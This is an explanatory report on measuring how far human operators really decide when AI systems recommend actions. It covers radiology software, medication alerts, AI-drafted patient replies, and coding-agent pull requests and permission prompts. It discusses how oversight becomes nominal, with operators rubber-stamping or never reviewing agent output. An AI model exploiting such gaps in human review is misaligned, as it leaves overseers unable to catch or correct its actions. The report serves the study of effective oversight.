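# Measuring how much human operators decide in AI-assisted work

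## What it means for the operator to decide

In much AI-assisted work, a system makes a proposal and a person has the final say. A radiologist confirms a suspected bleed that software has marked on a head scan. A judge receives a defendant's risk score with advice to release him, and orders the release. A programmer approves a change to a program made by a coding agent, an AI system that edits files and runs commands. All three click "accept" and leave the same kind of record. But the radiologist may have found the bleed before she looked at the software's mark, the judge may have followed the advice because the court expects judges to use the score, and the programmer may never have opened the changed file. The record shows that a person approved each action, but not whose judgement determined it.

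The operator is the person who receives the system's recommendation and has the formal right to accept, change or reject it. A recommendation is anything the system proposes, such as a diagnosis, a risk score with advice, a draft, a code change or a command. The system may be a large language model or a simple formula that adds up points for age and past arrests. Effective decision authority is how much the operator's own judgement determines what happens. An operator who holds the formal right may have very little of this authority.

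Some AI safety proposals for handling powerful AI assume that operators do decide. In *Engineering the future*, a chapter of Keep The Future Human, Anthony Aguirre, who heads the Future of Life Institute, argues for "Tool AI", meaning systems that people control and use rather than systems that replace them. This kind of control requires people to stay centrally involved in what the system does and not delegate the key decisions to it. Aguirre adds that most current AI systems already have this character, which is a factual claim about people at work that researchers can test. If operators approve almost everything without the time or knowledge to judge it, a system can formally meet the requirement while its recommendations settle the key decisions.

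### From proposal to outcome

Several steps lie between a recommendation and its consequences, and the operator can lose influence at any of them. Software that looks for bleeding on head scans, an example that Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026), in *Keeping an Eye on AI*, work through, shows what happens at each step and what researchers can measure there:

| Step | In the radiology case | Measure |
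|---|---|---|
| The system frames the options | The software marks a region and shows a probability of bleeding | Difference between decisions with the recommendation and decisions without it |
| The operator looks | The radiologist examines the marked region and the rest of the scan | Review time: how long she examines the recommendation before acting |
| The operator judges | She compares the mark with what she sees | Catch rate: the share of wrong or harmful recommendations she stops, for instance in a planted-error test, where researchers insert a known error |
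| The operator accepts or changes | She confirms the finding or rewrites the report | Acceptance rate and override rate: the shares of recommendations she lets through, and rejects or replaces |
| The action runs | The report goes to the emergency team | Approval settings: whether the action waits for her consent |
| A result follows | The patient receives treatment, or does not | Difference between outcomes with the operator and outcomes without her |

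Each measure covers little beyond its own step. A review time of forty seconds shows how long the scan was on the screen, but the radiologist may have been thinking about something else. A high catch rate shows that she can recognise the kind of error the researchers planted, but it is little evidence of whether she has the authority to act on it.

The framing step is easy to overlook because it ends before the operator starts work. Douer and Meyer (2018), in *The Responsibility Quantification (ResQu) Model of Human Interaction with Automation*, divide the work of a person and a machine into four functions: acquiring information, analysing it, choosing an action and carrying it out. Designers can automate each function to any degree. An operator may therefore be free to choose the action even when the system supplies her options and everything she knows about the event, and she has no independent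 source to check its output against.

Operators of coding agents can set in advance how many steps they will take part in. A permission prompt pauses the agent so the operator can approve or reject a single action, such as running a command. With an auto-approve setting, actions run without that approval, and the operator looks at and judges them afterwards or not at all.

Gaube and colleagues describe oversight as a loop in which the overseer monitors, assesses the risk, decides and intervenes, and the intervention changes what there is to monitor next. A radiologist who sees the same false alarm every week can correct each report, but she can also tell a clinical lead about the pattern, who may then suspend the software for the affected patients. Counts of clicks on single scans do not measure this authority over when the software is used.

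### Formal and real authority

Economists have long studied the gap between a right to decide and control over the decision, in firms and without any reference to AI. Aghion and Tirole (1997), in *Formal and Real Authority in Organizations*, call the right to decide formal authority and the effective control over decisions real authority. Their model has a superior and a subordinate who must choose among projects whose payoffs neither of them knows at the outset. By making an effort the superior learns all the payoffs with probability E, and otherwise learns nothing; the subordinate does so with probability e. An informed subordinate proposes the project he likes best. An informed superior picks her own favourite, whatever he has proposed. An uninformed superior approves his proposal, because a blind choice of her own could turn out much worse. Her expected payoff is

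u = E·B + (1 − E)·e·α·B − g(E),

where B is the value to her of her favourite project, α the fraction of that value she can expect from his favourite, and g(E) the cost of informing herself. The middle term is the rubber stamp. There the subordinate has real authority, although the superior could have overruled him at any moment. Nothing in the model makes her lazy or gullible: given what she knows, approval is the best she can do.

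If the operator is treated as the superior and the AI system as the subordinate, the model shows why a log of approvals is hard to interpret. In one version of the model, α is the probability that both parties prefer the same project. The superior overrides a proposal only if she is informed and prefers a different project, which happens with probability E × (1 − α). If she informs herself one time in five and α is 0.9, she overrides 2% of proposals. A superior who informs herself every time also overrides 2% if α is 0.98. Their override rates are the same, even though the first has real authority over a fifth of decisions and the second over all of them.

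Aghion and Tirole list conditions that shift real authority to a subordinate while the superior keeps formal authority, including overload, urgency and lenient rules. All of these apply to an operator with a long queue of alerts. But in their model, an uninformed subordinate admits his ignorance and recommends doing nothing, which makes it fairly safe to approve what he does propose. Many AI systems offer no such protection. A classifier, for example, can return a score for a scan quite unlike those in its training data, so approving everything is riskier for an uninformed operator than for the uninformed superior in the model.

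Operators also need more than information. Faas, Kerstan and colleagues (2025), in *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI*, summarise an account by Sterz and colleagues that sets four conditions for effective oversight: the means to intervene, enough knowledge to recognise a risk, self-control (which an exhausted overseer lacks) and the motivation to do the job properly. A formal right to override provides at most the means to intervene. Gaube and colleagues warn of arrangements that lack even this, where people are responsible for preventing harm but have no power to prevent it.

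### Agreeing, deferring and deciding

An operator agrees with a system when both reach the same answer independently. She defers when she adopts the answer because the system gave it. She decides when the answer depends on her own judgement, so that she would have answered differently if the evidence had looked different to her. Operators often agree and decide at the same time, as when a radiologist has already seen a bleed that the system then flags. Rejections alone do not show that an operator is deciding, because someone who turns down every tenth recommendation to look diligent is not judging any of them.

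Agreement by itself does not show how the advice affected the person, as Raees and Papangelis (2026), in *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, point out in their review of how researchers measure reliance on AI. Guo, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance*, build this point into a definition. They write the operator's own prediction as yᴴ, the system's recommendation as yᴬᴵ and the final choice as a, and define the level of reliance as

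γ = Pr[a = yᴬᴵ | yᴬᴵ ≠ yᴴ],

the probability that the operator ends with the system's answer given that her own was different. Where the two answers coincide, reliance has no value at all, because following the system and following oneself lead to the same act.

*Knowing About Knowing* (2023) defines the corresponding quantities in an experiment as fractions. The agreement fraction is the number of final decisions that match the system's, divided by all decisions. The switch fraction is the number of times the person switched to the system's answer, divided by the number of times she at first disagreed with it. For example, two radiologists might each read a hundred scans. One agrees with the software on 90 scans from the start and keeps her own view on the other ten. The other agrees at first on 60 and switches to the software's answer on 30 of the remaining 40. Both have an agreement fraction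 of 90%, but their switch fractions are 0% and 75%.

An operator can adopt the system's answer without deferring to it. A radiologist may look again at the region the system marked, see a bleed she had missed, and change her report because of what she now sees. Lange (2025), in *Epistemic Deference to AI*, distinguishes two ways of using an output. On the view he calls AI preemptionism, the output of a demonstrably superior system should replace the user's own reasons. On the "total evidence" view, which he defends, it should join them as one reason among others. The argument for replacement is that if the system is reliably more accurate than the operator, mixing in her own opinion will tend to make the answer worse. Lange replies that even a very reliable system can miss something the user knows, and that its opacity makes such gaps hard to notice. He recommends deferring by default, but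 withholding or revisiting deference when the question lies outside the system's validated domain, when there are signs of bias or recurring error, when a comparably reliable authority disagrees, or when the user has evidence the system probably did not consider.

An operator who followed that rule would rightly accept most recommendations, and she would exercise her authority only in the exceptions. To find out whether she has that authority, researchers would have to observe what she does when one of Lange's conditions holds, which may be rare in ordinary work.

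The distinction is harder to apply to drafts and code. Research on AI-assisted decisions has mostly studied systems that predict a single label, and *Measuring and mitigating overreliance to build human-compatible AI* (2025) notes that this lets researchers treat reliance as accepting or rejecting all or part of an output. But two competent programmers seldom write the same lines, so judging whether a programmer "would have given the same answer" as the agent requires a criterion for sameness, such as whether both versions pass the same tests.

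### Automation bias

Automation bias is the tendency to follow an automated recommendation instead of checking for oneself. Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita (2024), in *AI Safety and Automation Bias*, describe it as over-reliance that can persist despite contradictory information, and warn that it erodes the user's ability to control an AI system. It leads to errors of commission, in which the operator acts on a wrong recommendation, and errors of omission, in which the operator fails to act because the system raised no alarm. Errors of omission are hard to identify from logs, because if the software marks nothing and a radiologist therefore misses a bleed, there may be no recommendation on record.

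Jovchevski, Buijsman and Neerincx (2026) argue in *What is Wrong With Automation Bias?* that an operator who mistakenly accepts a system's output shows automation bias only if she had access to evidence against it. Someone with her expertise must also have been able to recognise that evidence as contrary by making the effort. If her workload makes checking impossible, the term does not apply, and the fault lies with whoever set the workload. They distinguish a weak form of the bias, in which the operator does not consult the contrary evidence, from a strong form, in which she considers it and still follows the system. They liken the weak form to negligence. They treat the strong form as deference and trace it to more trust than the system's performance warrants.

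Someone who is unsure of her own judgement and has good experience of the system may be acting sensibly when she sets her view aside, so the strong form of automation bias may not be a bias at all. Jovchevski and colleagues accept that deference can be rational where a system reliably and significantly outperforms people at tasks they cannot verify. But they describe a loan officer who tentatively judges an applicant with irregular income to be creditworthy, and who knows that the scoring system learned from data with too few such applicants. He still follows its high-risk label because the system has usually been right. His lack of confidence does not excuse him, since he had a specific reason to distrust the system in this case. The example is convincing, but it also shows why strong automation bias is hard to establish from outside. The verdict depends on what the officer knew about the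 system, which a record of his decision would not normally contain.

Institutional pressure can also make operators defer to a tool. Jovchevski and colleagues mention physicians who risk gaining a reputation for overprescribing, and even losing their licences, if they depart from a prescription-monitoring tool. Such a physician may have a sound opinion and not overtrust the tool, yet her opinion does not determine the prescription. Legal tests of human involvement have to deal with this situation as well.

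### Two counterfactual questions

Whether an operator decided depends partly on what would have happened otherwise. One can compare what happened with what the operator would have done without the recommendation, or with what would have happened without the operator. The size of the difference, in decisions or outcomes, is the counterfactual influence of the recommendation in the first case and of the operator in the second.

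An operator's unaided baseline is what she would have decided without the recommendation. *Beyond AI advice* (2026) measures it in two ways. Where people had recorded an answer before the advice appeared, the researchers could see who changed their answer. Where they had not, the researchers compared them with a group that worked on the same cases without AI. If 40% of that group disagree with the system on a case, and only 10% of the people who saw its advice do, the advice has moved 30 of a possible 40 percentage points, an acceptance rate of 75%. Asking for an answer in advance gives a baseline for each person, but it makes her form an opinion that she might not have formed in ordinary work. The group comparison avoids this problem but doesn't show which individuals changed their minds.

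Asking what would have happened without the operator means imagining that the recommendation took effect by itself. Douer and Meyer distinguish role responsibility, the duties an organisation assigns to a person, from causal responsibility, the person's actual contribution to the outcome. They argue that someone with full authority to override may have only a minor effect on the probabilities of the various outcomes. They discuss an earlier measure based on whether a person's act was pivotal, meaning that the outcome would have changed if she had acted otherwise. It assigns her a responsibility of 1/(N + 1), where N is the smallest number of changes to the situation that would make her act pivotal. If a command runs only when two reviewers both approve, and both do, each is pivotal and scores 1. If one approval is enough and both approve, each would be pivotal only if the other's approval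 were removed, so N is 1 and each scores ½. Douer and Meyer object that this measure applies to one known set of past actions, whereas a designer needs to know the person's average contribution over many uncertain future events. They estimate that average with information theory.

The two questions can have different answers for the same decision. Suppose a tool recommends releasing a defendant. If the judge would have detained him but releases him because of the recommendation, the recommendation changed the decision, but removing the judge would have changed nothing. If she planned to detain him and does, removing the recommendation would change nothing, but removing the judge would set him free. The recommendation may also prompt her to choose something that neither she nor the tool would have chosen alone, such as release with electronic monitoring, in which case both made a difference.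 If she would have released him anyway, removing either one would change nothing, so the case can't show who decided. An ordinary log of accepted and rejected recommendations doesn't distinguish this last case from the one in which the judge changed her mind, because she clicked "accept" in both.

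## Acceptance and override rates

Acceptance and override rates are easy to calculate for any system that records whether operators accept or reject its recommendations, which helps to explain why researchers use them so often. *Alert fatigue measurement in clinical decision support* (Ray, Wilson and colleagues, 2026) examined 22 systematic reviews of alerts in medical software and found that the most common measures were the number of alerts, the override rate and the acceptance rate.

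Acceptance and override rates add up to 100% only if operators either accept or reject every recommendation. Operators also edit recommendations, ignore them, or accept them and later change their minds, so researchers have to decide how to count each of these cases.

### What counts as accepting

Medication alerts show how much depends on such decisions. Hospital prescribing software typically applies fixed rules. It checks each order against a stored list of dangers, such as two drugs that interact badly, and warns the prescriber when it finds a match. The prescriber overrides the warning by going ahead with the order.

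Some alerts block the screen until the doctor responds, while others let her keep working without responding. Ray and colleagues allow an override to include a dismissal, a limited response or no response. Suppose 100 alerts appear, and a doctor follows 20, rejects 30 and doesn't respond to the other 50. If non-responses count as overrides, her override rate is 80%. If researchers exclude them, it is 60%. She may not have noticed those 50 alerts, in which case 50 of the 80 overrides in the higher figure were not decisions.

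The recorded click can also differ from what the doctor did next. *An Evaluation of Drug-Drug Interaction Alerts Produced by Clinical Decision Support Systems* (Alanazi, Alalawi and Aldosari, 2023) examined a hospital in Medina, Saudi Arabia, where software raised 7,098 interaction alerts for inpatients in 2020. Doctors overrode 92.2% of them. But the two most common reasons they gave were that they would follow the recommendation to monitor the patient (33%) or to adjust the dose (27.1%). A doctor who kept the order and then did what she had written was following the advice. If these cases counted as acceptances, the override rate would fall to about 37%.

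Logs can also overstate acceptance. *Appropriateness of Alerts and Physicians' Responses With a Medication-Related Clinical Decision Support* found that many doctors who changed an order after an alert later prescribed the original drug again. The study therefore counted an identical prescription for the same patient within 48 hours as an override, even though the doctor had at first appeared to comply.

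Acceptance rates also depend on the unit counted. If one prescription sets off three alerts and the doctor cancels it, a count of alerts may record three acceptances for one decision. Similarly, a programmer can approve a large set of changes with one click, which a count of lines would record as thousands of acceptances.

### The arithmetic of a 97% acceptance rate

Even when everyone agrees on how to count, the acceptance rate combines three quantities. Let b be the share of recommendations that are bad, f the share of good recommendations that the operator rejects, and s her catch rate. Good recommendations make up 1 − b of the total, and she accepts 1 − f of those. Bad ones make up b of the total, and she lets through 1 − s of those. Adding the two groups gives

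acceptance = (1 − b)(1 − f) + b(1 − s).

Take 10,000 recommendations, of which 1%, or 100, are bad. One operator hardly looks at them. She stops 10 of the bad ones and rejects 287 of the 9,900 good ones, so s is 10% and f is 2.9%. She has rejected 297 recommendations in all, and her acceptance rate is 97.0%. A second operator stops all 100 bad ones and rejects 198 good ones, so s is 100% and f is 2%. She has rejected 298, and her acceptance rate is also 97.0%. Users of coding agents approve permission prompts at about this rate, and other combinations produce it as well:

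| Operator | b | f | s | Acceptance rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hardly looks | 1% | 2.9% | 10% | 97.0% |
| Stops every bad recommendation but rejects some good ones | 1% | 2% | 100% | 97.0% |
| Rejects 3% at random | 1% | 3% | 3% | 97.0% |
| Makes no mistakes | 3% | 0% | 100% | 97.0% |
| Rejects only bad recommendations but misses most of them | 20% | 0% | 15% | 97.0% |

An operator who rejects at random rejects the same share of good recommendations (f) as of bad ones (s). If her judgement tracks quality, she rejects bad recommendations more often, so s is larger than f. The acceptance rate does not reveal that difference. When only 1% of recommendations are bad, an operator who goes from catching none of them to catching all of them lowers her acceptance rate by just one percentage point. Rejecting slightly more of the good recommendations would lower it by the same amount.

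The override rate does limit how high the catch rate can be once b is known. An operator can't have stopped more bad recommendations than she rejected in total, so her catch rate is at most the override rate divided by b. In the last row of the table, that limit is 3% divided by 20%, or 15%. So if an audit found that 20% of a system's recommendations were bad, operators who accepted 97% of all recommendations must have missed at least 85% of the bad ones. If the audit found that only 1% were bad, the same operators could have caught all of them or none. Even a near-zero override rate, as in some public offices, is proof of missed errors only if the recommendations are wrong more often than operators override them.

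Similarly, if the override rate is higher than the share of recommendations that are bad (b), some overrides must be mistakes, and f is at least (override rate − b)/(1 − b).

### Overridden medication alerts

Doctors override most of the drug-interaction alerts they receive. The preprint *Exploring Alert Fatigue, Mitigation Strategies, and Enhancing Drug-Drug Interaction Alert Acceptance* (O'Sullivan, Starkey and Pirmohamed, 2025), which had not been peer reviewed, combined the available studies and estimated an override rate of 79.8% (95% confidence interval 73.0% to 86.7%). Rates in individual studies ranged from 55.4% to 95.7%.

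An override rate of 79.8% does not by itself show that prescribers exercise a great deal of independence. It is hard to interpret without b, here the share of alerts that are irrelevant to the patient. If half of all alerts were irrelevant, prescribers would be overriding at least about 60% of the relevant ones. If four fifths were irrelevant, the same rate could come from prescribers who override only irrelevant alerts.

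Few researchers have tried to find out which is closer to the truth. Only 3 of the 22 reviews that Ray and colleagues examined reported how many overrides were appropriate, meaning that the doctor had good clinical reason to go ahead. Where the reviews explained how the original studies judged this, clinicians had assessed the cases against published criteria and guidelines. O'Sullivan and colleagues found that estimates of inappropriate overriding ranged from 3.2% to over 90%. Because these estimates vary so widely, readers can infer almost nothing from the pooled override rate about how well prescribers judge alerts in general.

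Some of the spread comes from differences between alerts. The US Agency for Healthcare Research and Quality (AHRQ) commissioned a rapid review of 33 articles on medication software. The review, *Computerized Clinical Decision Support To Prevent Medication Errors and Adverse Drug Events*, concludes that whether an override is appropriate depends largely on the type of alert. Ray and colleagues describe a study in which drug-interaction alerts had the highest rate of inappropriate overrides but not the highest override rate, so a hospital that used override rates to find its most dangerous alerts would have picked the wrong ones.

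Rates also differ greatly between hospitals in the same country. *Retrospective descriptive assessment of clinical decision support medication-related alerts* covers about 4.4 million alerts at two Saudi hospitals, where prescribers overrode 95% of them, giving no reason for 37.7%. *The Reasons for Physicians and Pharmacists’ Acceptance of Clinical Support Systems*, also from Saudi Arabia, reports that doctors accepted between 71% and 78% of alerts, depending on whether the patient was an outpatient, an inpatient or in the emergency room. The alerts in the two studies were different, so the gap of more than 60 points in acceptance does not establish that the doctors differed in judgement or obedience. Many alerts in the second study concerned single doses above a maximum, where a doctor can comply by changing a number.

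### When overrides reflect poor alerts

The two hospitals with the 95% override rate generated 323 alerts for every 100 medications doctors ordered for inpatients, and nobody can give much thought to three warnings per drug. Some alerts also leave the recipient with no sensible way to accept them. *A Systematic Approach to Screen, Identify, and Correct Malfunctioning Interruptive Alerts* lists several. One was meant for staff admitting a patient to hospital but appeared by accident when an outpatient provider opened the patient's record. Another was supposed to help nurses identify patients at risk of suicide, but it appeared after the nurse had completed the suicide assessment and offered no action to take. Overriding such an alert requires no clinical judgement, and a hospital that fixed or removed it would lower its override rate without changing how staff think.

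Repeated false alarms may also lead doctors to dismiss the occasional true alert, because overriding can become a habit, as *Identifying false-positive drug allergy alerts based on drug tolerance assertions* describes. In the formula, a high b raises f. The doctor then rejects most of what the system proposes but decides very little, because she would have overridden any alert, whatever it contained. This is the reverse of automation bias, but it has the same effect on her authority over the individual case.

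Ray and colleagues caution against diagnosing this kind of alert fatigue from a high override rate. If fatigue were the cause, they argue, doctors would override all types of alert at similar rates. Large differences between types suggest that doctors are still choosing which alerts to override, perhaps badly. They propose measuring fatigue as a significant and sustained fall in appropriate responses from an established baseline, which requires following the same operators over time and judging the alerts independently.

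Alerts can have an effect even when doctors override most of them. The AHRQ review found moderate evidence that prescribing software with medication alerts reduces medication errors, and weaker evidence that it prevents harm to patients, despite high override rates. Doctors who override four alerts in five still change one in five of the orders that triggered an alert, and those may be the orders where the warning was needed.

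### Drafted replies to patients

A medication alert warns a doctor about a drug she has already chosen, whereas a drafting tool makes its suggestion first. When a patient messages a clinic, a large language model drafts a reply, and the clinician can start from the draft or write her own.

*Artificial Intelligence–Generated Draft Replies to Patient Inbox Messages* measured how often clinicians in primary care and in gastroenterology and hepatology used AI-generated drafts to reply to patients. On average, clinicians used 20% of the drafts available to them. Average use by role ranged from 11% among primary care nurses to 44% among primary care clinical pharmacists.

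The 20% describes the typical clinician. It averages each clinician's personal rate, so someone who answered five messages counts as much as someone who answered five hundred. The study also gives average counts per clinician: 79.3 replies, 59.4 of them with a draft available, and 8.6 in which the clinician used the draft. Clinicians therefore used about 14% of available drafts (8.6 of 59.4), which measures how often a draft succeeds. About 11% of all replies (8.6 of 79.3) began with AI text, which measures how much of the correspondence the system affects.

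None of these figures measures how much of a draft reached the patient. *A scoping review of studies on secure messaging through patient portals* covers 35 studies of AI-drafted replies and reports low adoption in real clinics and a near-universal need for clinicians to edit drafts before sending them. If acceptance meant sending the draft unchanged, the acceptance rate would be close to zero. Researchers in this field often measure edit distance instead, which is the number of changes between the draft and the message the clinician sent. But edit distance doesn't account for how much each change matters. Deleting "not" from "do not take this with alcohol" has serious consequences, but it counts as a smaller edit than a harmless rewrite of the greeting.

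Low use does not necessarily mean that AI drafts are poor. In the studies covered by *A systematic review of early evidence on generative AI for drafting responses*, independent raters frequently judged the drafts equal to clinicians' own replies in information and better in communication style. Clinicians may decline a good draft because reading it takes longer than typing two sentences. This is plausible because the scoping review found that drafts were longer than the replies clinicians write themselves. The formula counts these refusals towards f, the rejection of good recommendations, although the clinician may have made a sensible decision about her time. A clinician may also read the draft and use its main point in her own reply, in which case the log records a rejection even though the system influenced the answer.

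### Merged pull requests

Code completion was the first form of AI recommendation that programmers used on a large scale. It suggests the rest of a line or the next few lines as they type, and they press a key to accept the suggestion or keep typing to dismiss it. The share of displayed suggestions that programmers accept is a weak measure of how much they decide, because they can accept a suggestion to see how it looks and then delete it, or type past one without reading it.

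Coding agents propose much larger units. On GitHub, the main site for sharing code, a contributor submits a pull request, a set of changes that the project's maintainers can merge or close. The merge rate serves as an acceptance rate. Automated contributions used to be merged much less often than human ones. *Merged, Not Measured* (2026) cites a 2021 finding that maintainers merged 37% of pull requests from bots and 73% of those from people.

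Maintainers merge pull requests from coding agents somewhat less often than human ones. *Code Change Characteristics and Description Alignment* (2026) reports merge rates of 76.8% for 31,268 closed agent pull requests and 82.8% for 6,135 human ones. *On the Use of Agentic Coding* (2025) reports 83.8% for pull requests that programmers made with Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, and 91.0% for human ones. *Agentic Refactoring* (2025) reports 86.9% for agent pull requests, but its sample contains only changes to Java files, and 94.3% of the pull requests came from OpenAI's Codex. That rate also counts pull requests that were still open. Among closed ones, the basis of the 76.8% figure, maintainers had merged 92.5%. Differences in agent, programming language and denominator can therefore change the merge rate by more than the gap between agents and people.

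Maintainers often merge agent code without changes. In the Claude Code sample, 54.9% of the merged pull requests contained a single commit (a saved set of changes), which means that nobody revised the code after submission. Maintainers merged 84% of all submitted pull requests, so they accepted about 46% unchanged. But most human pull requests in the study were also merged without revision, so this doesn't show that maintainers are less strict with agents. The programmer who submitted the pull request may also have corrected the agent's work beforehand, which the pull request's log does not record.

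A merge alone doesn't show whether anyone reviewed the code. *Who Finishes the Job?* (2026) cites research in which 61.4% of agent pull requests had no record of human review. The share that nobody reviewed is probably lower, because a maintainer may read the code carefully and merge it without leaving a comment.

Rejections have equally mixed causes. *Who Finishes the Job?* also cites a finding that only 35.7% of rejected agent pull requests showed a clear failure by the agent. *Merged, Not Measured* mentions an inspection of 717 closed agent pull requests in which 33% of the rejections had no visible reason. In a hand-coded sample described in *Reviewing Beyond the Change* (2026), most rejections were pull requests that reviewers abandoned, duplicates, or code that failed to build or pass its tests. A duplicate may contain excellent code, and an abandoned pull request is a recommendation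 that somebody ignored. When the tests failed, automated checks found the fault, and the maintainer may only have confirmed it. *Where Do AI Coding Agents Fail?* (2026) also reports that unmerged agent pull requests fail more automated checks and involve larger changes. A fall in the merge rate could therefore come from better tests, even if maintainers review the code no more closely than before.

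### Code that survives

If a merge says little about judgement, one can ask how much of the agent's code people keep. Baumann, Padmakumar and colleagues (2026), in *SWE-chat*, collected almost 18,000 sessions in which programmers worked with coding agents on public projects. By replaying every edit the agent made and comparing the result with the code the programmer finally committed, they could trace individual lines. They computed two rates:

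coding efficiency = agent lines in the commit ÷ all lines the agent wrote

code survival rate = agent lines in the commit ÷ agent lines still present when the agent finished

Coding efficiency was 59.4% and the survival rate 65.4%. The survival rate is higher because it ignores lines that the agent wrote and later replaced. Baumann and colleagues note that agents typically rewrite their own code after the user objects and asks for something different, so the survival rate leaves out some of the clearest cases of a person deciding. Users deleted most of the other lost code, about 30% of everything the agents wrote, before committing.

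These figures suggest much more active selection than merge rates do, but the two don't conflict. A programmer can discard a third of what an agent writes and submit the rest as a pull request, which a maintainer then merges whole. The merge rate doesn't include the code the programmer rejected during the session.

Users kept more of the agent's code in "vibe coding" sessions, in which the agent wrote at least 99% of the committed code. Coding efficiency was 65.0% in these sessions and 55.9% in those where person and agent both contributed code. Baumann and colleagues say the output may have been better suited to the task, or users may have scrutinised it less. Their security data give some support to the second explanation. An automated scanner found 0.47 new vulnerabilities per 1,000 committed lines in vibe-coded commits and 0.15 in collaborative ones, and one would not expect better code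 to have three times as many. The comparison isn't conclusive, however, because the two kinds of session may involve different kinds of program.

The measure has its own weaknesses. When a user abandons the agent's work entirely, the session may never enter the dataset, which makes agents look more efficient than they are. A user could also rewrite a deleted line elsewhere in her own words, but this seems rare. In a manual check of 100 deletions, 92 did not reappear in any form. Coding efficiency rose from 44.3% in the April 2026 release of the data to 59.4% in September. Part of the rise may come from a different mix of users and tools rather than from better agents or more trusting users. Over the same months, the number of projects grew from 205 to 707, and the share of sessions with Claude Code fell from 85% to 69%.

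Researchers can also track code after it is merged. If maintainers accept bad code without noticing, someone may have to change it later, and early changes would then be a delayed sign of a poor decision. Studies disagree on whether human code survives longer than agent code. *Revisiting the Survival of Agent-Attributed Code* (Rahman, Begoug and Shihab, 2026) describes one study that found that human lines survived longer than those of every agent it covered, and another that found no significant difference.

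To see how much of the disagreement came from method, Rahman and colleagues followed 854,139 lines from 2,802 merged pull requests and analysed them in 88 ways. They varied, among other things, whether to count lines, blocks of lines or whole pull requests, and whether a renamed variable counts as a change. Their main statistic was the hazard ratio, which compares how likely agent lines and human lines are to be modified at any given moment after the merge. A ratio above 1 means people or agents modify agent code sooner than human code.

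Code from agents that work under a person's direction, mostly GitHub Copilot, tended to last longer than human code. The choice of method changed the size of this difference but almost never its direction. For Devin, an agent designed to work autonomously, the result depended on the method. When the analyses compared code across projects and treated every line as independent, 15 of 22 found that Devin's code was modified sooner. But lines in one project tend to change together, in the same commits. Once the analyses allowed for this, only 3 of the 22 still found a difference, no more than when the researchers shuffled the labels at random. None did when comparing code within the same project.

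Code may last because the maintainer judged it well or because nobody has opened the file since, so long survival is ambiguous evidence about the original approval. *Merged, Not Measured* cites a study of 1,210 merged bug fixes in which merging was a weak indicator of the code's quality afterwards.

### Reading the rate by quality, stakes and operator

An acceptance rate is more informative when researchers stratify it, computing it separately for different kinds of recommendation and operator. The most useful split is between good and bad recommendations, because it replaces one number with the two that matter, f and s. An operator who accepts 98% of good recommendations and 5% of bad ones is clearly exercising judgement, while one who accepts 97% of both is not, at least on the features that make a recommendation good or bad.

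The split takes a lot of work because someone other than the operator has to judge each recommendation. Researchers assessed the appropriateness of 307 of the 4.4 million alerts at the two Saudi hospitals. The split also favours cases with clear answers. The researchers who counted repeat prescriptions within 48 hours excluded drug interactions and other alerts whose appropriateness was difficult to evaluate. Yet operators' judgement is most needed in difficult cases, where their decisions are also most likely to differ from the system's for good reason.

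An override rate should be judged against the quality of the recommendations the operator sees, which may differ from the system's average. In *READY or Not*, Chatrath, Zhu and colleagues (2026) tested AI agents that audit patient records, with a rule that passes some of the verdicts to a clinician. Two of the agents were almost equally accurate alone, at 72.8% and 72.5%. To bring the combined system to 76%, clinicians had to review 39.2% of the first agent's cases but only 29.6% of the second's, because the rule was better at picking out the second agent's errors. Clinicians reviewing the second agent's verdicts would therefore see a higher proportion of bad ones and should override a larger share, so comparing the two groups' override rates would be unfair to one of them.

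Splitting the rates by stakes shows whether operators take more care when mistakes would do more harm. Prescribers at the Belgian hospital UZ Leuven overrode 88.2% of 38,409 drug interaction alerts labelled "very severe", according to *Overall performance of a drug–drug interaction clinical decision support system*. For the drug combinations with the most alerts, override rates ranged from about 81% to 93%. Prescribers evidently gave the label little weight, though the label may have been wrong. An overall rate can also obscure dangerous cases when harmless ones are more common. At the two Saudi hospitals, warnings about duplicate prescriptions appeared very often, but assessors most commonly judged drug-allergy alerts to have been wrongly overridden.

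*Analyzing the impact of pharmacogenomics-guided nonsteroidal anti-inflammatory drug alerts in clinical practice* reports acceptance rates for one type of alert at two levels of risk. The software warned doctors who prescribed anti-inflammatory painkillers to patients whose genes cause them to break the drugs down slowly. Doctors accepted 70% of the alerts for patients with the slowest metabolism and 61% for those with intermediate metabolism. They responded to the level of risk, but the difference was modest.

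The same data show much larger differences between operators. Emergency doctors accepted 96% of the alerts, doctors in family and internal medicine 48%, and rheumatologists 43%. Clinicians also varied widely in how often they used drafted replies, with a standard deviation (27 percentage points) larger than the average rate. An overall acceptance rate of 50% could come from a group in which everyone weighs each case, or from one in which half the operators accept everything and the other half nothing.

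Differences in acceptance rates between operators reflect differences in judgement only if their cases are alike. Doctors accepted only 40% of the painkiller alerts when the patient had taken such a drug before, but about 96% when the patient had not. Rheumatologists treat many people with long-standing joint pain, who have probably taken these drugs for years, so their low acceptance rate may be due more to their patients than to independent judgement. Similarly, Yoshioka, Monno and colleagues (2026), in *Let's Make Every Pull Request Meaningful*, analysed 40,214 pull requests and found that characteristics of the submitter were the dominant factor in whether maintainers merged a contribution, for both agent and human code. A maintainer with a high acceptance rate may receive most of her pull requests from people she has good reason to trust.

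## Time spent reviewing

An acceptance rate doesn't measure whether the operator looked at what she accepted. Review time can help by ruling out a full review when it is too short, but it can't prove that one took place. A programmer who approves a 300-line change after two seconds has not read it. If she approves it after twenty minutes, she may have spent them reading the code, or answering email while the code was open in another window.

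### Recording review time

Most software stores the time of each action, so the easiest way to estimate review time is to measure the gap between opening a recommendation and accepting it. This covers every case with little effort, but it counts the whole gap as review. If a radiologist opens a scan, takes a phone call and confirms the finding ten minutes later, her recorded review time is ten minutes. Researchers can discard very long gaps, but this also removes the cases she thought about longest.

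Timestamps can also make a careful operator look careless. Suppose a lawyer reads twenty AI-written contract summaries over an hour and approves them all at the end. If the software logs only the approvals, they appear a second apart.

Screen-time software counts only the time when the review window is in front and the operator is using the mouse or keyboard. This excludes interruptions such as phone calls, but it also excludes thinking and any checking done elsewhere. For example, a lawyer who checks an AI-drafted brief has to look up the cited cases in a legal database. This is probably the most valuable part of her review, and a timer attached to the draft would miss it.

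Eye tracking comes closer to measuring attention than review time does. A camera estimates where the operator is looking, so researchers can see whether a radiologist looked at the rest of the scan or only the region the software marked. Eye tracking needs special equipment, and people may behave differently when they know someone is recording their gaze. They can also look at a paragraph without taking it in.

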